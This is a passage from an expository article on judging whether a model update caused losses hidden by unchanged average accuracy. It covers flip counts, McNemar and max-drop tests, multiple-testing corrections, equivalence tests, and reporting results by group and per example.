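The drop on stoves was larger than this, but it isn't conclusive either. Suppose the classifier had 1,000 classes of 50 images, overall accuracy fell by 4 points and 10% of the results flipped. Even if all classes were equally affected, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one of them lost 11 images, or 22 points. The connection with microwaves makes a real loss more plausible, but the participant found that connection in the same photographs that showed the drop. Testing the model on new pictures of stoves with and without microwaves would show whether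 the loss is real.

### Testing one subset

For a subset chosen in advance, there is a simple test of whether the loss could be chance. The version of McNemar's test that Kübler and colleagues propose uses only the flips, since the other examples carry no information about which model is better. If the change did no net harm, each flip is equally likely to be negative or positive, like the toss of a fair coin. With $b$ negative and $c$ positive flips, the probability of at least $b$ negative ones is

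$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}} \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}$$

This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. "One-sided" means it tests only for losses, and "exact" means it uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of an approximation. For nine negative flips and one positive, the sum is 10 + 1 = 11 and $p$ = 11/1,024, or about 0.011. That is fairly strong evidence of a loss if the developer had decided beforehand to test that class.

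A $p$ of 0.011 is weak evidence if the developer found the class by searching through 1,000. In the example with 10% random flips, one or two classes would have a $p$ at least that low by chance, and about 12 would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Testing many subsets

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 classes, the threshold becomes 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. Fourteen negative flips with no positive ones give $p$ = 0.00006, just above the threshold, so a class needs at least 15 for its loss to be significant. In a class of 50 images, that is a loss of 30 points. With one positive flip, the class needs 18 negative ones, for a net loss of 34 points.

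So a per-class test on ImageNet can miss real losses of 20 points. A formula in Kübler and colleagues for the chance of detecting a loss can be turned around to give the number of examples needed:

$$n \approx f \left( \frac{t + 0.84}{\delta} \right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the loss to be detected, $t$ depends on the threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss. At a flip rate of 10%, detecting a 5-point loss takes about 250 images for a single class chosen in advance ($t$ = 1.64), and about 900 images per class when testing 1,000 classes ($t$ = 3.89). A developer who can't collect that many can test fewer subsets, or use one set of images to pick a few classes that may have lost accuracy and another to test only those.

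A more flexible alternative to the Bonferroni correction is the "max drop" test, which Kübler and colleagues designed for models evaluated on several benchmarks. For each benchmark $i$ it calculates

$$z_i = \frac{b_i - c_i}{\sqrt{b_i + c_i}}$$

and takes the largest value. A computer then keeps the number of flips in each benchmark but assigns their directions at random, many thousands of times. The $p$-value is the share of these simulations in which the largest $z$ is at least as high as the real one. Because each simulation also picks its worst benchmark, the result allows for the search. The same procedure works for classes or groups of users if they don't overlap.

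### What flip counts can and can't tell

Kübler and colleagues applied their tests to several versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, using 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The original model's accuracy was 42.43%. The last column is for all the questions together:

| Version | Negative flips | Positive flips | Flip rate | Net change (points) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.31% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
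| 8-bit weights | 577 | 549 | 4.45% | −0.11 | 0.21 |
| FP8 (8-bit floating point) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.71% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.03% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.63% | −1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

Running the original model a second time flipped 331 answers, even though it was supposed to give the same output every time. Rounding errors can depend on how the computer groups its calculations, and one changed word can alter the rest of a long answer. All but three of these flips were on mathematics problems, for which the model writes out its reasoning. Other changes that should make no difference, such as using another type of chip, flipped up to 2.8% of the answers.

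Kübler and colleagues use these results to criticize judging compressed models by their raw flip rates. Dutta and colleagues had called a flip rate of 5% or more significant. By that standard, the FP8 model would count as damaged, even though it has slightly more gains than losses. With 8-bit attention and cache, the flip rate is almost the same, but accuracy clearly falls. The 5% threshold can also miss real losses. An 8-bit version of the larger Llama-3.3 70B flipped only 4.18% of answers, but its accuracy fell by 0.61 points ($p$ = 0.00001).

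The criticism is right if the question is whether the model became less accurate on average. But the FP8 model missed about 10% of the questions the original had answered correctly, while a rerun of the original missed 1.5%. Someone whose software relied on those answers would have reason to care. The test of net loss also gives the same result wherever the flips occur. If all 1,095 negative flips were on questions from one group of users and all 1,106 positive flips were on questions from another, $p$ would still be 0.60.

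The results for single benchmarks include a milder case of this. With 8-bit weights, the model lost only 0.11 points overall, well within the noise, but it had 17 negative flips and only 4 positive ones on the science questions of GPQA. The max drop test, which allows for the choice among six benchmarks, gives $p$ = 0.014 for this version. That is reasonable evidence of a small loss, about one point of accuracy on GPQA, that the combined test missed. It would be more convincing if Kübler and colleagues had tested fewer versions, since one in twenty harmless versions would fall below 0.05 by chance.

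The FP8 model shows the opposite error, in which noise could be mistaken for a real loss. It had 424 negative flips and 377 positive ones on mathematics, which gives a $p$ of about 0.05 if that benchmark is tested alone. But a drop of this size is unremarkable for the worst of six benchmarks, and the max drop test gives $p$ = 0.28.

### Repeated answers and split samples

When a model's answers vary from run to run, asking each question several times gives a better estimate of its accuracy on that question. But Kübler and colleagues warn against counting the repeats as extra questions. Three negative flips and no positive ones give $p$ = 0.125. If five identical runs produced the same three flips, counting them as 15 flips would lower $p$ to 0.00003 without adding any evidence.

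The solution is to average each question's answers first, so that every question has one score for the old model and one for the new. A permutation test then swaps the old and new scores on a random selection of questions, recalculates the average loss, and repeats this many times. If a loss as large as the real one is rare among the shuffled results, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test also suits graded scores. On TruthfulQA, where each answer is scored by its similarity to a correct one, the test gave $p$ = 0.00001 for the 4-bit model. Converting the scores to right or wrong first raised $p$ to 0.042.

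Repeated answers don't remove the selection effect, so Zhang and colleagues used one half of the answers to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. Reynolds points out that this estimates the loss on the chosen questions, some of which were chosen because of bad luck in the first half.

A constructed example gives a sense of the size of both effects. Suppose that a change lowers accuracy from 60% to 40% on a tenth of the questions and leaves it at 50% on the rest, and that each version answers every question 20 times:

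| Estimate for the worst tenth | Apparent loss |
|---|---|
| True loss | 20 points |
| Same answers used to choose and measure | about 32 points |
| Half to choose, half to measure | about 6 points |

The split estimate is so low because only about 30% of the questions chosen really got worse. It still reflects a real loss, since it would be zero on average if nothing had changed. Zhang and colleagues' first method, which subtracts a simulated noise floor, would leave about 5 points here. More answers per question would make all the estimates more accurate.

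Reynolds also simulated questions on which a model does equally badly before and after a change, with a true loss of zero in the worst tenth and an expected failure rate of 0.80 in the riskiest tenth. With split samples, the estimates were nearly correct, at 0.0013 for the loss and 0.79 for the failure rate. The simulation doesn't show how often real models fail this way, because Reynolds built the failures in.

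### A worst category that didn't hold up

*What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) reports a striking result that disappeared after allowing for selection. Twelve model configurations answered each question about venture-financing documents 20 times. Alam counted a question as unstable if its 20 answers weren't all the same, and grouped the questions by clause type. In the median configuration, the worst group had 2.64 times the average instability rate.

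But the worst category was also the smallest. Alam then compared the low end of the worst category's confidence interval with the high end of the interval for the average. By this standard, no configuration's worst category was above the average, and Alam withdrew the claim. The standard is strict, so some categories may really be less stable, but there were too few data to identify them. Alam recommends never quoting a worst-category figure based on fewer than five tasks.

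Alam also found that, on average, 18.7% of one model's five least stable questions were among another model's ten least stable. In a similar check, shuffling each model's results among the questions gave an average overlap of only about 2%, and none of the 2,000 shuffles came close to 18.7%. So some questions are unstable for several models, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' tests with irrelevant text, where the worst tenths of questions barely overlapped.

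### Differences between training runs

Running a finished model twice measures only part of the noise, because retraining it usually changes many more answers. About 12.8% of the ImageNet results flipped between the two small networks that Yan and colleagues trained. If those flips were scattered at random, a typical class's accuracy would differ by about 5 points between them.

Averaging results over more networks reduces noise. Random differences between training runs would shift a class's result by about 2.3 points with five networks for each version, but only about 0.9 points with 30.

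The variation may not be completely random, either. When Zhang finetuned DeiT-III without pruning it, the changes in class accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Only 10% of the predictions changed, and if those changes were random, the standard deviation would be at most 4.5 points. The difference suggests that finetuning alone helped some classes and harmed others.

### When the test finds no loss

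When a test finds no significant loss in a small group, the group may have too few examples to detect one. To claim that a change did no harm, a developer has to rule out any loss large enough to matter. In an equivalence test, the developer sets a margin in advance and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. At a 10% flip rate, the 95% interval for a class of 50 images extends almost 9 points in each direction, so the developer could rule out only very large losses.

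Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* to compare groups of speakers in a test of their own company's detector of AI-generated speech. They set a margin of 2 points and a confidence level of 99%. As a check, they divided sets of 2,560 recordings into random halves, where any difference must be noise. In two of four cases, the interval extended beyond 2 points, once as far as 2.7. Groups of 1,280 recordings were therefore sometimes too small to pass even when there was no real difference between them.

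The choice of margin matters as much as the sample size. The detector was 98.7% accurate for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% accurate for those from the west. The interval for the difference ran from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so Müller and colleagues counted the regions as equivalent. But the interval excludes zero, and the error rate was about 77% higher for western speakers (2.3% versus 1.3%). Whether that difference is negligible depends on how much an error harms the person affected.

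## What an evaluation should report besides the average

How much a loss in accuracy matters depends on which users it affects, and a developer rarely knows everyone who will use a model. A report on a new version should therefore let users check the examples they care about. The developer already has most of the figures needed for this from a test it has run.

### A report that exposes the loss

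In an invented case, a developer adds many pictures of fiddler crabs to the training data of an animal classifier and retrains it. The test set has 100 species with 100 photographs each. Before looking at any results, the developer decides to report accuracy separately for rock crabs, which look similar to fiddler crabs, and for five regions of the world.

The developer also needs a noise floor, and gets one by retraining the old version with nothing changed except the random numbers. (For a language model, simply running the old version again is a good start.) Changes are in percentage points unless the table gives counts, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

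| | Old version | New version | Change | Change from retraining alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy, all 10,000 photographs | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.0 (−0.6 to +0.6) | −0.1 |
| Top-5 accuracy, all photographs | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0 (−0.3 to +0.3) | 0.0 |
| Negative and positive flips, all photographs | – | – | 430 and 430 | 412 and 402 |
| Top-1 accuracy, rock crabs (100) | 82% | 52% | −30 (−40 to −20) | +1 |
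| Top-5 accuracy, rock crabs | 97% | 97% | 0 (−3 to +3) | 0 |
| Multi-label accuracy, rock crabs | 84% | 55% | −29 (−39 to −19) | +1 |
| Negative and positive flips, rock crabs | – | – | 33 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Rock crabs labeled "fiddler crab" | 9 | 38 | 29 more | 1 fewer |
| Errors among all "fiddler crab" answers | 20 of 100 | 44 of 132 | +13 | 0 |
| Top-1 accuracy, Africa, the worst region (800) | 62.0% | 62.1% | +0.1 (−2.1 to +2.3) | −0.4 |
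| Mean loss in the worst tenth of species | – | – | 7.4 | 5.0 |

Average top-1 and top-5 accuracy are both flat, and the total number of flips is close to what retraining alone produces. The loss shows up in top-1 accuracy on rock crabs. Of the 36 rock crab examples whose result changed, 33 went from right to wrong. That split would be statistically significant even if the developer had found it by testing all 100 species.

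Top-5 accuracy on rock crabs didn't change because the right label mostly dropped from first place to second, behind "fiddler crab". Multi-label accuracy fell almost as far as top-1 accuracy, so nearly all the new answers are mistakes rather than acceptable alternatives.

The two lines on fiddler crabs show that the new version wrongly applies that label more often. A third of the photographs it labels "fiddler crab" show something else, up from a fifth. Accuracy on photographs of fiddler crabs rose from 80% to 88%, so that figure alone would suggest only an improvement. As with the cars and wheels, the developer should probably look for a fix in the class that the misclassified photographs are assigned to.

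The ten species in the worst tenth lost 7.4 points on average, compared with 5.0 from retraining alone. This difference is only a weak hint, because nine of them lost about as much as chance would produce, which pulls the average well below the loss on the other one. The figure is most useful when nobody has identified the right subset to check, because an unusually high value is a reason to search for one.

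Accuracy on photographs from Africa did not change, but the new version still gets 38% of them wrong. A report that gave only changes in accuracy would make the model's performance on these photographs look fine.

### Which groups to name in advance

In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue for reporting separate figures for each group, because an average can hide poor results for a small group. A system that is right about all 90 people from one group and wrong about all 10 from another is still 90% accurate overall.

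*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a standard document of one or two pages to accompany a released model. A model card describes the model's intended uses and gives separate results by group, by equipment such as the type of camera, and by conditions such as lighting. It also gives results for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible.

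Results for combinations of groups matter because a system can have acceptable accuracy on each of two groups and still perform badly on people who belong to both. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023) cites a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but had an error rate of 0.8% for men with lighter skin and 34.5% for women with darker skin.

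But there are far too many combinations of attributes to report them all. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 subsets, if each subset can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore the attribute. A test set of 10,000 examples would have only about ten examples for each full combination of the ten attributes, and by chance alone, many subsets would appear to have lost accuracy.

Barocas and colleagues address this by distinguishing confirmatory evaluations from exploratory ones. In a confirmatory evaluation, evaluators test a few hypotheses they fixed beforehand, while in an exploratory one they look for hypotheses to test later. The developer of the animal classifier had a reason to choose rock crabs beforehand, since the new training data made confusion with fiddler crabs likely. Past complaints and the intended use are also good reasons to choose a subset. The report should include any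 other subsets the evaluators find, but as findings that need testing on new data.

Some benchmarks already define a subset worth reporting separately. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested compressed models on 2,000 questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions deliberately give too little information to single out a person, so a model may answer from a stereotype. Storing the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 4 bits lowered its accuracy by 4.45 points overall but by 9.10 points on these ambiguous questions, and the share of biased answers to them rose by 4.7 points. Accuracy on the other questions changed much less, so the average understated the loss in the ability the benchmark was meant to test.

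### Small groups and error rates

Small groups have wide intervals, which show users that the test can't rule out a serious loss. If developers leave these groups out because their intervals are wide, users might think there was no problem.

Finer groups make it harder to tell models apart. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted about 135,000 votes on language models' answers by the topic of the prompt, trying between 100 and 600 topics. More topics gave more specific descriptions, but the chance that two models' results would overlap grew almost in proportion to the number of topics. They settled on 400 as a compromise.

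The better solution is to collect more examples from the group. Gender Shades, the study of face classifiers that Burnell and colleagues cite, found that women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one existing image set and 4.4% of another. It introduced a new set with roughly balanced groups instead.

Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. A system that correctly recognizes 99% of one group and 90% of another may look good for both, but it fails ten times as often for the second group. A report should therefore include error rates, which make this difference obvious. It should also include error counts, because the group with the largest relative increase in errors may not have the largest absolute increase, as happened with men and women in CelebA.

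### When group membership is missing or private

A developer can look up the species in each photograph in an animal data set, but may not know the race or age of the people in a face data set. Barocas and colleagues discuss asking the people themselves, which is the most reliable method but is impossible for most existing data sets because they include no contact details. Guesses based on appearance can be wrong, and they impose labels that people might reject. Some people may not want the evaluation at all, because a data set that records their group could harm them.

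Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves, or else stating clearly that the labels are someone else's perception. An evaluator can also report results by observable properties, such as lighting, glasses or skin tone. This avoids only some of the difficulty, because results by skin tone don't establish results by race.

Data protection law has been a further obstacle in the European Union, though it has eased somewhat. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a recent amendment to the AI Act extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. The amendment doesn't supply missing labels or resolve the objections of people who don't want to be labeled.

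### When a gap between groups misleads

A model can score low on a group without treating it badly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups, because they contain different mixes of easy and hard cases.

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on sharp photographs and 70% accurate on blurred ones, whichever region they come from. If 10% of the photographs from Europe and 40% of those from Africa are blurred, its accuracy is 92.5% for Europe and 85% for Africa, entirely because more of the photographs from Africa are blurred.

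Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to test for this. Let $V$ be the property that might explain the gap, here blur, and let $A_a$ be the accuracy on group $a$. The evaluator reweights all the examples so that they have the same mix of $V$ as the group, calculates the accuracy $M_a$ on the reweighted examples, and subtracts:

$$T_a = A_a - M_a$$

For Africa, both terms are 85%, so $T_a$ is zero. A value well below zero would mean that the model does worse on the group than blur can explain.

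A value of zero in the controlled comparison doesn't make the model's failures acceptable. The model may do badly on blurred photographs only because its makers trained it on too few of them, which they could fix. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that when a model fits the data poorly, the controlled comparison can't separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones, so they recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary group results.

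Their objection is weaker when comparing two versions of a model. On a fixed test set, each group has the same photographs before and after the update, so a harder mix can't create an apparent loss. If accuracy on African photographs had fallen by 10 points, blur might explain why those photographs were vulnerable, but the updated model would still be less accurate on them.

A loss on the African photographs in a test set may not appear on other African photographs, depending on how the examples were chosen. If most of them came from a single national park, the result might not hold elsewhere. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when selection has biased the data, neither ordinary group results nor controlled ones are valid without assumptions about how the bias arose. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem in NIST's test of face recognition. The systems failed more often to match photographs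 of Asian people, possibly because more time had passed between the two photographs of each person. An evaluation should therefore report where each group's examples came from.

### Failure rates that a user can act on

Reporting absolute failure rates by group can also reveal that a system is good enough for one use when the average suggests that it isn't. Reynolds constructs the case of a law firm that wants an AI system to draft research memos, which lawyers then check. The firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of the checked memos. It tests 200 requests of each of two kinds:

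| Kind of request | Memos with a serious defect after checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | 1 of 200 | 0.5% |
| How much notice of dismissal is reasonable? | 18 of 200 | 9.0% |
| Both together | 19 of 400 | 4.75% |

If the firm saw only the combined rate, it would reject the system for both uses, even though the system works well for termination clauses. With a limit of 5% instead, it would accept the system for both, including the use where it fails 9% of the time.

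Some failures should not go into an average. Two of the checked memos on notice periods still cited a source that nobody could find. For Reynolds, no number of good memos can make up for such a citation, so the report has to count these failures separately. It also has to give the total number of memos, even when the count is zero, because finding no false citation in 200 memos doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

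Real tests also contain failures that measures of change miss. In Alam's benchmark of questions about financing documents, 6.3% of model-question pairs produced no right answer in 20 attempts. Two of the twelve model configurations raise this figure because they were very small and much less accurate than the others.

### Results for each example

No developer can guess every subset that users will care about. Publishing a file with the result for each example solves much of this problem, because users can then group the examples themselves. For the animal classifier, the file would need only 10,000 rows, each with a photograph's identifier and both versions' answers. Model cards can't replace this file. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a card for two versions of a system that detects toxic comments, the first of which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay"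 and "lesbian". The card shows that the second version improved, but it doesn't show which individual comments went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Burnell and colleagues call on researchers to publish the result on every test example, along with the example's labels and known features. They cite a breast cancer screening system that was more accurate overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six found. Its developers couldn't easily explain these errors. Someone who saw only the overall score would not know about these errors, which are a reason to use the system alongside radiologists instead of in their place.

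Results for each example also help to find defects in the test. Alam checked whether the evidence for each answer was in both the source document and the excerpt shown to the models, and 36 of 470 questions failed. Models gave inconsistent answers to these questions about three times as often as to the others. A developer who saw only the average might have blamed the models for the inconsistency. Alam released all 112,800 answers, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

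Few evaluations release their results for each test example. Burnell and colleagues report that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences gave their full results, but this figure comes from a 2018 study and is weak evidence of current practice. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that researchers still rarely share such data, even though every benchmark run produces it. They have started an archive, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models, which is evidence that large releases are feasible. Its coverage is uneven, with results from only 11 models for some data sets and from 252 for others.

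Burnell and colleagues mention several reasons for the slow progress, including competition for the top of leaderboards, page limits at conferences, and researchers' fear that someone else will find flaws in their systems. Companies may also worry about giving competitors an advantage. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and that no standard format is likely to prevent misleading cards soon.

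Developers may train later models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and publishing medical records or photographs of people raises privacy problems. But the developer can often withhold the examples and still publish each one's identifier and whether the model got it right, which is enough to count flips. Grouping the examples requires knowing more about them, so Reynolds suggests secure access or independent auditors where the data must stay private. His proposed test is whether a later user can check the claim that matters to them. To make that possible, the developer must also keep the exact model version, the prompts and settings, any repeated answers and the scoring decisions.

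### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires something similar to the group lines in the table. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on. Annex IV requires the developer's technical documentation to cover accuracy for those groups as well as overall.

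As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that on 24 July the EU published a regulation amending the Act. The regulation moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The delay gives a European committee time to write compliance standards for developers, and much will depend on how specific those standards are about groups.

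Even then, the two provisions cover how well a system performs for a group, not how an update changed that performance. A customer could compare the instructions for two versions and notice a fall in accuracy, but would learn nothing about flips. The words "where appropriate" also leave developers some discretion, and the provisions wouldn't apply to an app that names crabs, because it is not a high-risk system.

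Medicine has an older precedent for reporting results by group. Mitchell and colleagues note that in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring clinical trial results to be broken down by characteristics such as age, race and gender. Trials that included only men had led to doses that were too high for women.

### When the average is enough

A detailed report takes work, and sometimes nobody needs it. Let $q_j$ be the share of class $j$ among the inputs a user will have, $A_j$ the model's accuracy on that class and $c_j$ the cost of an error. The expected cost per input is

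$$\sum_j q_j \, (1 - A_j) \, c_j$$

If every error does the same amount of harm, $c$, and the user's inputs have the same mix of classes as the test set, this simplifies to $c(1 - A)$, where $A$ is ordinary top-1 accuracy. Average accuracy is then the only test result the user needs. A museum labeling a million archived animal photographs might be in this position if the archive resembles the test set and every error takes staff the same few seconds to correct. Both versions of the classifier would leave about 200,000 errors to correct.

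The update's effect on accuracy depends on the mix of images. For a marine biologist whose photographs are half rock crabs and otherwise resemble the rest of the test set, the update would lower accuracy from 81% to 66%. The biologist can calculate this from the results for each class, but not from the unchanged 80% average. Similarly, Jung and colleagues built a tool for language models that lets users choose and weight the topics that matter to them. The ranking they studied also reflects a particular mix, since about 30% of its prompts concern programming and software development.

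Once people have relied on the old version, fixing one error may also no longer make up for introducing another. Suppose the museum's staff have corrected all the old version's mistakes, and someone then runs the new version on the whole archive and overwrites the labels. The positive flips save no work, because the staff had already corrected those labels. At the flip rate in the table, about 43,000 photographs that the old version had labeled correctly would have wrong labels, and the staff would also have to redo most of their corrections.
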